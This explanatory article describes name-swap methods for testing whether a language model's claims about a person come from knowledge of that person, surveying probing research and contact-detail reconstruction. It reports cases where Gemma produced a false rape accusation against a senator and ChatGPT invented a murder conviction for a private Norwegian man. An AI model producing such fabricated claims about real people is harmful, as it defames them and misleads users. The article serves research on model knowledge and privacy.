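# Name-swap tests: does a language model's claim about a person rest on knowledge of that person?

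## What a name swap is meant to show

A name-swap test is meant to show what a language model's claim about a person depends on. The tester changes only the person's name in a prompt and compares the two outputs. For example, a model will probably complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", the home country of Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books. The tester then replaces her name with an arbitrary Portuguese one, "Maria Fernandes". If the completion is still "Sweden", the name apparently made no difference, and the claim is a template answer, meaning one that the wording would produce for almost anybody. If the completion changes, say to "Portugal", something about the name mattered, but this doesn't prove that the model has learned who Lindgren was.

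That conclusion may be wrong, because the outcome depends on the replacement name as much as on the model. A model whose training data contained neither woman could still produce "Sweden" for one and "Portugal" for the other because the names look Swedish and Portuguese. With a Swedish replacement such as "Karin Söderqvist", the completion may well remain "Sweden" even if the model has plenty of information about Lindgren.

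In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) explain the reasoning behind the more careful versions of the test. They took 995 public figures and gave each up to four control names, which are replacements that share some features of the original name, such as gender, origin or spelling, but don't refer to the same person. They then put every name into identical text. They argue that any difference in the output comes from the model's knowledge of the target person, the one named in the original prompt. This is an argument by elimination, so it holds only as far as the control names match the target person's name in every respect other than identity.

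Asking a model whether it recognises a person is simpler than a name-swap comparison, but it is a poor substitute. Wang and Song also tried this, with a prompt that forbade guessing. For control names unrelated to the celebrity's, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a positive answer in 5.1% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 19.9%. These figures are upper limits on pure invention, because the screening removed only fairly prominent people and some of the remaining names may belong to real people of minor fame.

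### How a model arrives at a claim

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation, made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, is the product of the individual steps:

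P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A swap therefore usually shifts probability from some continuations to others, rather than changing the answer outright. Suppose that "Sweden" has a probability of 0.90 after Lindgren's name, 0.85 after Söderqvist's and 0.02 after Fernandes's (the figures are invented). Replacing Lindgren with Söderqvist then lowers the probability by 0.05, while replacing Lindgren with Fernandes lowers it by 0.88, for the same model and the same claim.

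Stored knowledge, often called parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can use without being given a text. It is held in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, not in a separate record for each person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, contrasts this with a search engine, whose index points to documents, so the operator can delete an entry. A language model has no such pointers. On Staufer's account, it has statistical associations that link a person, a property and a value (for example, Lindgren, country of birth, Sweden).

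A model tends to hold considerably more of these associations about people with a larger web presence. Staufer tested 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For each fact, phrased several ways, the model had to rank the true value above 100 wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, did so in 38.8% of phrasings for the well-known half and 22.4% for the others.

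A model has little or no information about many people, but there is always a most likely next token. The model will therefore still produce a fluent claim about such a person unless it has been trained to decline such questions.

### Four sources of a claim

A model can complete a sentence about a person from the wording alone, without using the name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because its training data strongly connect "London" with "was born in" (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*).

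A leading question may do the same with a more serious claim. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025), a United States senator, reported how the company's Gemma model answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?". The model produced an accusation of non-consensual acts, set during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. Blackburn writes that there has never been such an accusation and that the campaign took place in 1998. The question already paired her name with the crime, so its wording is a plausible source of the accusation, though a single name cannot prove this. The mention of the Tennessee State Senate fits her career and probably came from the model's memory. Because one answer can contain claims from different sources, a tester has to examine each claim separately.

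The spelling and sound of a name also hint at gender, language and country (name-form cues). Saynova and colleagues give the example of predicting that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea, which requires no information about anyone with that name. According to *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), models learn statistical links between character patterns and nationalities and extend them to names that were not in the training data. These links are loose because a name like "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and migration and international marriage loosen them further. They also describe people with a given name as a group, and *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) points out that a first name does not determine any one person's gender, ethnicity or traits.

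A model may also base a claim about a person on what it knows about other people with similar names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts nationality by prompting a model to recall famous people with the same or a very similar name. Because the model uses stored knowledge about those people rather than the person in question, a name-swap test groups such a claim with those based on name-form cues.

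A name swap tests whether a model's claim about a person comes from stored knowledge of that person. If it does, the claim is person-grounded. "Sweden" may or may not be person-grounded, as Saynova and colleagues point out using the Lindgren sentence. A model can produce the word from knowledge of Lindgren or by guessing from a Swedish-sounding name, and the word alone is not enough to tell which.

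Finally, a user or program may put a text into the prompt, such as a news article, a CV or web search results. The model can then take the claim from the text and needs no memory of the person. If the model does this, it should make the same claim about the new name when the tester changes the name throughout the text.

### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim is text-grounded if the supplied text supports it, regardless of what the model remembers. It is true if it fits the facts about the person. Anyone can check both by reading the text and a reference work. Whether a claim is person-grounded depends on why the model produced it, and reading the claim does not show that. A claim can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

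If hundreds of web pages repeat the same wrong birth year for an actor, a model may learn the error and output it with no supporting text in the prompt. That claim is person-grounded but false. In the opposite case, only the text supports the claim. Wang and Song wrote short texts in which a celebrity's name belongs to someone different, such as "a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada". If a model labels this person a plumber, the label fits the text, but it is false of the celebrity and doesn't come from the model's memory. A claim can also be true without any grounding. A model with no information about a little-known Swedish nurse will often get her country of birth right from her name.

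A fact check would pass the claim about the nurse and fail the one about the actor, which is the opposite of the right result for someone who wants to know what the model has learned about these two people.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when the tester wrongly classes a claim as person-grounded. This would happen if the tester replaced the Swedish nurse's name with "Maria Fernandes". The completion would change from "Sweden" to "Portugal", which would look like evidence that the model knows about the nurse.

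A false negative occurs when the tester classes a claim as a template answer although it rests on knowledge of the person. For example, the model answers "Sweden" for both Lindgren and Söderqvist, and the tester wrongly concludes that it has no knowledge of Lindgren's birth.

This second error is hard to avoid, because either memory or the form of the name can be enough to produce the same answer. A swap measures only what knowledge of the person adds to the other sources of the answer. When a fact is easy to guess, that knowledge may add almost nothing, even if the model knows the fact well. A narrower question helps. Lindgren's name suggests Sweden but hardly suggests Vimmerby, the small town she came from, so answering "Vimmerby" for her and not for other Swedish names is much better evidence that the model knows about her. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance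 than a changed answer is of knowledge, provided the control name is well matched.

Many published name swaps are scored the opposite way, so a reported "name effect" can be good or bad depending on what the swap was for. A bias audit examines whether a model treats people differently because of what their names suggest, and a changed answer counts against the model. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) starts from BBQ, a set of questions that probe for social stereotypes, and replaces stated nationalities with culturally typical names. The change reduced the number of stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them. A model also fails if the name affects its answer when the task is to label a supplied text. Wang and Song report that GPT-5.6 Luna, given only the information that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, labelled her occupation as entertainment. The label is true,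 but it is a mistake for that task because the text doesn't support it.

### An invented murder conviction

The source of a claim matters in practice when the claim is damaging. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a data protection organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?". ChatGPT answered that he was a father whose two young boys had died in a pond in Trondheim in 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to kill a third son. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and according to noyb the age difference between his sons closely resembles the one in the story.

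There are two possible explanations for this mixture. The model may have learned a few facts about Holmen in training and made up a story around them. Or it may have produced a story that it would have told about many Norwegian men, and the correct details were coincidences. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so naming it correctly by chance would be unremarkable. Three sons with a similar age gap are harder to explain as coincidence. The complaint quotes the answer for only one name, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A name swap could have helped. This would have meant asking the same version of the model the same question with a hundred other Norwegian men's names, and counting how often a murder, Trondheim and three sons appeared in the answers.

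The result would help determine which remedy is suitable. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its results about Holmen are accurate. The model may hold associations about Holmen, which would give OpenAI something to remove. But if the story comes from a template for Norwegian names, a correction tied to his name would leave other Norwegians exposed to the same story.

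ChatGPT has since begun to search the web when users ask who somebody is, and it no longer repeats the accusation, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges. The search gives the chatbot text to work from but does not reveal what, if anything, the model's parameters contain about Holmen. In November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with the Irish data protection authority by then leading the case.

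## Choosing the replacement name

The name "Astrid Lindgren" suggests a woman and probably a Swede, breaks into a certain number of tokens, and refers to one particular author. Any replacement keeps some of these properties and changes the rest, so the choice of replacement determines what the test measures.

### No name at all

The simplest replacement is a generic subject such as "this person", which removes everything the name conveyed. If the claim stays the same, the remaining wording is enough to produce it. If the claim changes, the name mattered, but the change could come from the gender or origin the name suggests or from the model's knowledge of the person.

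A pronoun removes slightly less, because "he" and "she" still convey gender. Saynova and colleagues used these two pronouns to find answers that the wording alone could explain. They counted an answer as one of these if it was among the ten most likely next tokens when a pronoun replaced the name. This rule is cautious, because it would discard "Sweden" as a template answer even if Sweden were only the tenth most likely country for an unnamed woman.

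Removing the name can also change the kind of answer the model gives. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave London as the founding place of an invented band, "Oasis of Prejudice". When Saynova and colleagues replaced the band's name with a generic subject, the model mostly produced years, so they couldn't tell whether the wording had suggested London. "This person was born in" has the same weakness, since either a year or a place can complete it.

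### An invented name

An invented name keeps the sentence about a named person, and the tester can match the original name's gender and apparent origin, as Wang and Song did for one of their four control names. If the model still makes the claim after several such replacements, the claim doesn't require knowledge of the target person. If the model no longer makes it, knowledge of the person is the most likely explanation, provided the names match well in other respects.

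Saynova and colleagues generated 2,000 personal names, half of them in the style of fantasy games and the rest German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" and Canada as that of "Balo Windhair". Neither person exists, so the model cannot have learned their citizenship. Using filters, the researchers attributed the first answer to the form of the name and the second to the wording of the question.

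But a model may associate an invented name with a real person. GPT-2 XL connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Saynova and colleagues had checked that no Wikidata entry had exactly the same name as an invented person, but this check cannot detect a famous surname. A tester should look up each part of the name as well as the whole.

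Wang and Song rejected a candidate name if it belonged to anyone with at least ten sitelinks, which are Wikidata's links to pages about that person on Wikipedia and its sister sites. This threshold is reasonable when the target is a celebrity, but it would be far too lenient for a private citizen such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because someone with nine such pages is much better known than he was.

The model also has to recognize the invented name as a person's name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that models can fail to do this when a name resembles something else. "Chelsea Lane", for instance, could be a woman or a street.

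### Part of the original name

Replacing "Astrid Lindgren" with "Astrid Söderqvist" keeps the first name, and with it the gender and some indication of age and origin. If the model still makes the same claim, the first name may be enough to produce it. This control works badly for people whose first name is almost unique to them, because a model given "Zlatan Söderqvist" might still make claims about football.

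"Karin Lindgren" keeps the surname instead, which tests whether the claim depends on the family name, as it apparently did for Nina Schopenhauer. The new first name should have the same gender as the old one so that the swap doesn't change gender too.

The two controls are most useful together. Wang and Song tried both with texts that left out a person's occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation for 17.0% of celebrities, but never for a control name that shared only the celebrity's first name or surname. This is good evidence that the model used knowledge of the particular person. Wang and Song left gender out of this comparison because a control with the same first name as the celebrity also suggests the same gender.

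A one-letter variant, such as "Astrid Lindgrem", keeps nearly all of the original name, but it could be read as either a different person's name or a misspelling of Astrid Lindgren's. Capable models often match such names to the celebrity. If the model repeats the claim for the variant, the claim may therefore still rest on knowledge of the person, and the tester should not dismiss it as a template answer. If the model doesn't repeat the claim, it may just need the correct spelling to retrieve what it learned about her. In Wang and Song's silent texts, one-letter variants produced the celebrity's details in only about 1% of cases.

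Staufer used stronger distortions, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe", together with the generic subject "This person". The generic subject is meant to remove what the model would predict about anybody, and the distorted names what it would infer from the sound or cultural associations of the name. The distorted names probably do this incompletely, because "Enaj" hardly suggests an English-speaking woman. An ordinary invented English name would be a better control for these associations.

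### Another real person

A real person's name brings that person's associations into the prompt, which is useful when the correct answers for the two people differ. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives the example of asking for the birth years of Adam Smith (1723) and Bessie Smith (1894). A model that gets both right almost certainly has information about both people, since nobody could guess these years from the names.

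The comparison fails if both names have the same correct answer. Astrid Lindgren and Selma Lagerlöf were both born in Sweden, for example, so a question about country of birth can't distinguish them. A question about exact birthplace would work, because Lindgren was born in Vimmerby and Lagerlöf at Mårbacka.

An early experiment showed how much a replacement name's own associations can affect the result. Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022), in *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles into 12 topics. They then replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the articles. Accuracy was 85.9% with the original names, 78.4% with random tokens in their place, and lower still, at 76.0%, with names chosen at random from other articles. Restricting the choice to names of the same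 type, such as a person for a person, made no significant difference (75.4%).

The model made more mistakes when names were replaced with random names than with random tokens. To find out why, Schouten and colleagues trained seven copies of the model from different random starting points and measured how far their predictions diverged. Divergence was 0.107 with random names and 0.150 with random tokens, so the copies agreed with each other more in the condition where they made more mistakes. The new names had evidently pushed them towards the same wrong topics, whereas the random tokens had mostly made them uncertain.

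Which properties of the name mattered depended on the task. When the model sorted articles, its error increased with the difference between the topics in which the old and new names usually appeared (a correlation of 0.19), while the difference in how common the names were was almost uncorrelated with error (−0.02). When the model predicted hidden words, the correlations were −0.02 for topic and 0.13 for frequency. These correlations are weak and come from one small model, but they suggest that a tester should match the two names on the properties most relevant to the claim. For example, a politician's name is a poor control for a claim about a novelist's occupation, because the model may have learned the politician's occupation too.

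### The same person under another name

An alias reverses the usual control by changing the spelling but keeping the person the same. "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" are the same footballer, but the two names have very little in common. A claim that rests on knowledge of the person should stay the same after this swap, while one that the model guessed from the form of the name may change, particularly if the alias suggests another country. Lindgren's maiden name, Astrid Ericsson, would be a poor choice for testing "Sweden" because it also looks Swedish.

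In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recall facts when the subject's name is changed. Their dataset, RedirectQA, takes its alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one that sends readers from "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" to the article on Stevie Wonder. It contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question uses the article's title and the other uses an alternative name. The alternative names fall into 33 categories, including birth names, pseudonyms, initials and common misspellings. Some of the names belong to organisations and other things rather than people.

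When only the name changed, all thirteen models switched some answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Differences in punctuation, capitals or accents had the least effect, aliases and abbreviations had the most, and misspellings were generally in between. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". It also correctly answered that David Guetta was a DJ, but answered that "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. The model wrongly answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question used his other name, "Pepillo II".

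In a preliminary test with 14,489 question pairs from an older dataset, Pythia-12B got exactly one question right in 23.7% of pairs. The model answered 7,106 questions correctly with the usual name, but got 2,821 of these (40%) wrong with the alternative. A tester who counted a claim as person-grounded only if the model also got it right under an alias would reject all 2,821. Some of these rejections would be correct, because the model may have guessed the original answer from the name. But many would probably be false negatives, in which the model has learned the fact but doesn't produce it under the less familiar name.

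Nishida and colleagues also examined whether models learn facts separately for each name. They counted how often the training text mentioned a subject under any name and under the exact name in the question, then correlated each count with accuracy while holding the other constant. For Pythia-12B, when questions used the subject's usual name, the correlation was 0.148 for all mentions and −0.009 for the exact name. When questions used alternative names, the correlations were 0.146 and 0.064. If the model stored facts separately under each name, mentions under other names shouldn't improve accuracy. Some knowledge therefore seems to carry over between names, though the correlations are small and cannot prove causation.

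Models often fail to connect an entity's different names. When asked directly whether two names referred to the same thing, Pythia-12B answered yes for only 33.4% of the pairs that did. Models may make the connection internally without being able to state it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that the internal activity of five models groups different mentions of the same entity fairly well, scoring between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures where 1 is perfect.

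Most of the thirteen models in the RedirectQA study were small, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Larger models were often more consistent, so current ones may lose fewer facts when the name changes. Even so, if a model stops making a claim when the person appears under an alias, that is weak evidence of ignorance. If it still makes the claim under a very different alias, that is much stronger evidence of knowledge, but only if it doesn't make the claim under matched control names. For example, a model could still answer "soccer" when "Pelé" is replaced with his full name because it guesses soccer for any Brazilian man.

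The scoring of a misspelled name depends on whose name the tester takes it to be. Wang and Song treat a one-letter variant as another person's name, so they count it as an error if the model still makes the claim, but Nishida and colleagues treat a common misspelling as the same person's name, so they count it as a success if the model still makes a correct claim. The tester has to choose an interpretation before seeing the results.

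### Matching length and rarity

Gender and origin are the obvious properties to match, but the number of tokens in the name can matter too. An and Rudinger put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers misled BERT, an early language model from Google. They tried to work out a name's group from these errors alone, by checking which group's average error pattern was closer. This almost always worked for groups that differed in race or gender but not in token length, and it also worked when only token length differed. The results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

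The number of tokens in a name is also linked to demographics. Among 5,748 first names from US voter files, An and Rudinger found that White and male names were more likely to be a single token, so a careless swap can change both token count and demographics. The tester has to count tokens separately for each model, because BERT treats "Nancy" as one token while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". Rough matching by length may not be enough. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), token count alone still separated famous Polish athletes from invented ones somewhat better than chance.

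Rarity is harder to match. A famous person's full name is common in training data because the person is famous, so an invented name cannot be equally common. The tester can still match the parts, replacing a common first name and a rare surname with another common first name and another rare surname. Some differences will remain. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tests models for racial and gender bias, acknowledges that names also suggest social class and that its design cannot separate the effects of class and race.

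### Changing every mention

In a longer prompt, the tester has to replace the full name and any nicknames, initials, abbreviations and uses of the surname alone. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) gives useful rules for this. Every mention of a person gets the same replacement, which matches the gender of any pronouns so that they can stay as they are. The replacement must not already appear in the passage or be a variant of the original, such as "Miriam" for "Mary".

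Words derived from a name can also reveal the original. *SynthWorlds* (2025) gives the example of a text that renames Albert Einstein but still says that einsteinium is named after him. Descriptions can identify a person too, as "the author of Pippi Longstocking" identifies Lindgren. Automatic tools that find names miss some names. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which describes models trained on text with the names removed, 10–13% of mentions remained.

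*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for renaming characters in questions about mock politeness. Its two lists of pseudonyms replace names, aliases and titles that contain a name, but preserve rank and relationships. A program checked that each replacement was reversible, and two language models checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The researchers dropped 17 of the 525 questions because these depended on the name or had problems nobody could resolve. Four of the five models tested still lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, although the dialogue and plot were intact.

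### Using several replacements

Any single replacement may have associations that the tester hasn't noticed. *What's in a Name?* (2020) therefore tried 50 random replacements for each name and reported the best and worst results alongside the original. *MemoReason* (2026) uses ten fictitious versions of each document. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a bias test, has five names for each combination of race and gender, and repeats the analysis with each name left out in turn to check that no result depends on a single name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used forty pairs of names, also five per group, and warns that even this many supports only limited conclusions about individual names.

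For a claim such as "Lindgren was born in Vimmerby", a good test would combine several invented Swedish women's names with at least one alias. The claim should disappear with the invented names and survive with the alias. Other questions need other replacements:

| Question | Replacement | The answer is probably yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wording enough to produce the claim? | A generic subject, such as "this person" | the claim stays the same |
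| Could the model have guessed the claim from gender and origin? | Several invented names that match in gender, origin, token length and rarity | the claim often stays the same |
| Is the first name enough? | The same first name with a different surname of similar origin | the claim stays, but disappears with a generic subject |
| Is the surname enough? | The same surname with a different first name of the same gender | the claim stays, but disappears with a generic subject |
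| Does the model need the exact spelling? | A one-letter variant | the claim disappears |
| Can the model tell two known people apart? | Another real person with a different correct answer | the model gives the correct answer for each |
| Does the claim depend on the person rather than the spelling? | A very different alias, alongside matched invented names | the claim survives the alias but not the invented names |

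## Answers that need no knowledge of the person

A model with no information about a person can still guess an answer from the wording of the question or the form of the name. An ordinary name swap exposes guesses based on the wording, but it can make guesses based on the form of the name look like knowledge of the person.

Researchers worked out much of this between 2019 and 2021, during a debate about whether language models could replace databases of facts. Most of the experiments used BERT, which has at most 340 million parameters and fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing text. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest, since current models have learned far more. But later models also make both kinds of guess, and the methods for detecting them still work.

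### A test of facts with a missing word

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, started the debate with a test called LAMA. They took facts such as Dante's birth in Florence, wrote one sentence for each type of fact ("____ was born in ____") and put the person's name in the first blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the second blank. Its answer was the word with the highest probability:

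answer = the word w that maximises P(w | name, sentence)

In LAMA, a model counted as knowing a fact if it gave the right word. The score is the percentage of facts known in this sense, averaged over the types of fact. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts of 41 types, taken from Wikidata. Some of these facts are about people, and others are about places, companies or products.

On this part, the two sizes of BERT scored 31.1% and 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues compared them with a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The baseline scored 22.0%. It has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common answers from the test itself, but its score still shows that a model could reach about two thirds of BERT's score without using the name.

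Results were more mixed on a smaller part of LAMA, drawn from Wikipedia biographies. The larger BERT named the right birthplace for 16.1% of people, against 4.6% for the baseline, so the wording alone cannot explain its success. For dates of birth it scored 1.4%, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.9%. Petroni and colleagues warned that a good score does not mean the model answered correctly for the right reasons.

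They also found that BERT did better on facts whose answer was common in its training text, but not on facts whose subject was common. One would expect this from a model that guesses popular answers, not from one that has read a lot about particular people. With later models, however, Staufer found higher accuracy for better-known subjects, as did Nishida and colleagues.

### Better prompts or better guesses

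A wrong answer in LAMA may only mean that the sentence was badly worded. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore looked for better wordings. They collected some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, and made others by translating a sentence into German and back. They then combined the wordings, giving each a weight learned from a separate set of facts:

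score(answer) = Σᵢ weightᵢ × log P(answer | name, wordingᵢ)

The smaller BERT's score rose from 31.1% to 39.6%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had underestimated the model's knowledge. Counting a fact as known if any one of the wordings produced it gave a score of 52.6%.

But LAMA's answers are very unevenly distributed. More than half of the people in its native-language questions speak French, so a wording that makes "French" more likely for everybody will raise the overall score. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, however many people share it. On this measure the improvement was smaller, from 22.8% to 26.6%. The baseline that always gives the most common answer dropped from 22.0% to 2.2%, so BERT was clearly doing more than repeating one word.

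Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that the new wordings mostly produced better guesses. To find out what the wording contributed, they hid both the subject and the answer, giving the larger BERT only "____ was born in ____". They compared its probabilities for the second blank with the answers it gave when the names were included. For more than half of the types of fact, the correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the relative frequencies of the answers matched perfectly. This held for the original sentences and for two sets of improved ones.

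A correlation like this would be unremarkable if the true answers were unevenly distributed too. Many people are born in large cities, so even a model that always answered correctly would often name them. To avoid this problem, Cao and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 types of fact, in which each answer to a question is correct equally often. The five most common answers account for 48.0% of facts on average in LAMA, compared with 7.8% in the new test. BERT's five most frequent answers made up 57.9% of its output on LAMA and still made up 52.2% on the new test, while its precision fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. The precision of RoBERTa, a related model from Facebook, also fell, from 23.65% to 13.59%.

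Some of this fall may instead have occurred because an even spread of answers contains more obscure places and professions, and BERT may have learned less about the people connected with them. Giving one fixed answer per question would not explain the remaining 16.47%, since it would have scored only 1.68%. Cao and colleagues describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the wording suggests likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. Their correlations describe whole sets of answers, so unlike a name swap, they cannot identify which individual answers were guesses.

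The paper's best evidence against the improved wordings comes from a question about where people worked. BERT answered correctly in 11.0% of cases after "used to work in", but in 40.3% after "was born in", which asks about birthplace instead. The second wording scored better because the places it suggests happen to resemble LAMA's list of workplaces. Across the three sets of wordings, the score also increased as the distribution of answers suggested by the wording alone came closer to LAMA's.

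For citizenship, the new wording may have fixed a faulty question as well as encouraging popular guesses. BERT scored zero with "is ____ citizen" and 43.6% with "returned to ____". The original sentence needs an adjective such as "Japanese", but LAMA accepts only the name of the country, so BERT probably lost points over grammar.

Worked examples in the prompt can also raise the score without adding knowledge of the person. Cao and colleagues put ten examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question, and precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. The examples mainly showed BERT what kind of answer to give. Among candidates of the right kind, such as cities, the correct answer moved up the ranking in 33.1% of cases and down in 31.5%, which is close to chance. The score rose by 43 percentage points for citizenship but fell by six for birthplaces. A tester who includes examples should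 therefore put the same ones before the control names.

Cao and colleagues did not test models that generate text, such as GPT-2, but Saynova and colleagues later found template answers there too.

### Guesses from the name

When Petroni and colleagues asked the larger BERT where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, its top two answers were Rome and Florence, with almost equal probabilities, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Conti came from Florence, but all five cities are Italian and so is his name, so BERT may have had no other information about him.

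Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found clearer examples among French-speaking actors. Asked for the native language of Jean Marais, the smaller BERT correctly answered French. It gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. The one correct answer was for an actor with a typically French name. Poerner and colleagues therefore designed a filter to remove questions that BERT could answer from the name. For Jean Marais, it works as follows:

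1. Split the name into "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Ask BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", and do the same for "Marais".
3. Take the three most likely answers for each part of the name.
4. If the correct answer, French, is among them for either part, delete the original question.

For questions about nationality or birthplace, the filter replaces "language" with "country" or "city". It deletes a question if any one part of the person's name reveals the answer. It deleted a question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because of his surname, and one about Harumi Inoue's nationality because of her first name. In all, it removed more than half of the questions about native language, language used and nationality.

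Poerner and colleagues also deleted questions about any subject whose name contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The smaller BERT's overall score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after this deletion, and to 20.2% after the filter for personal names was added. The larger BERT's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% and then to 23.0%. So most of the overall fall has little to do with people. The filter for personal names affected only a few types of question, but its effect on those was large.

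The remaining questions might simply have been harder, and a second model helps to check this. It is a version of BERT in which Poerner and colleagues replaced each written name with a list of numbers representing the person, derived from how Wikipedia mentions and links to them. This version had no access to the name's spelling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after both deletions.

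| Question about a person | BERT with the written name | BERT with numbers in place of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 72.2 → 45.8 | 85.8 → 81.9 |
| Language used | 65.0 → 37.7 | 54.0 → 42.9 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 → 9.8 | 26.4 → 20.3 |
| Place of death | 27.9 → 15.5 | 29.7 → 21.5 |

For native language, ordinary BERT lost 26.4 points and the version without spellings lost only 3.9, which is good evidence that BERT had been guessing from names. For place of birth, the losses were 11.3 and 6.1, so perhaps half of BERT's loss came from harder questions.

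The filter deletes the question about Jean Marais even if BERT had learned his native language from an article about him. It also leaves in questions that BERT could answer from the wording. A model that defaults to "French" could still get many of the remaining native-language questions right. Jiang and colleagues tested their improved wordings on the filtered questions. Scores were much lower overall, but the improved wordings still beat the originals by a wide margin, so their gains did not come only from names that give away the answer.

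### Addresses that follow a pattern

A name can also supply an answer letter by letter. Many email addresses consist of a first name, a dot, a surname and a popular domain, so a model can often construct one correctly for somebody it has never encountered. Earlier privacy research had often treated a correct address or phone number as proof that the model had memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested that assumption in 32 languages. They measured how much of the target, s, the prompt, p, already contained:

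c(s, p) = length of the longest run of characters shared by s and p ÷ length of s

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it treats the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two results, weighted by the length of each part. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Balo Windhair is" and the address consists of "balo.windhair" and "gmail". The prompt contains all 12 letters of the first part and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is therefore (12 + 4) / 17, or 0.94. If the address consisted of "bw1974" and "nordpost", the longest shared run in each part would be a single letter, and the overlap would be 2/14, or 0.14.

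Luo and colleagues took names, email addresses and phone numbers from mC4, the public collection of web text used to train the models they tested. In one experiment they gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an address or number in mC4. The largest multilingual model, mGPT3-13B, reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The email addresses it reproduced had an average overlap of 0.90 with the prompt, compared with 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the successful prompts already contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

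They also gave the model only a person's name, or a name and one contact detail. It produced 172 correct email addresses across six forms of the question, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail accounts, and on average the name supplied nearly all of the part before the @ sign (an overlap of 0.95). The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and the digits of each were in the email address in the prompt.

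These results would mislead a tester who relied on an ordinary name swap. If the tester asks for a second person's address, the model will build a different one from the second name. The answer would change with every swap, so any correct address would look like knowledge of the person.

The most convincing evidence comes from people whose addresses were not in the training data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 records of such people and repeated the experiments. The success rate rose with the overlap in almost exactly the same way as before. The models could not have memorised these addresses, so they must have worked them out from the prompt, and they could have done the same for the addresses in the training data.

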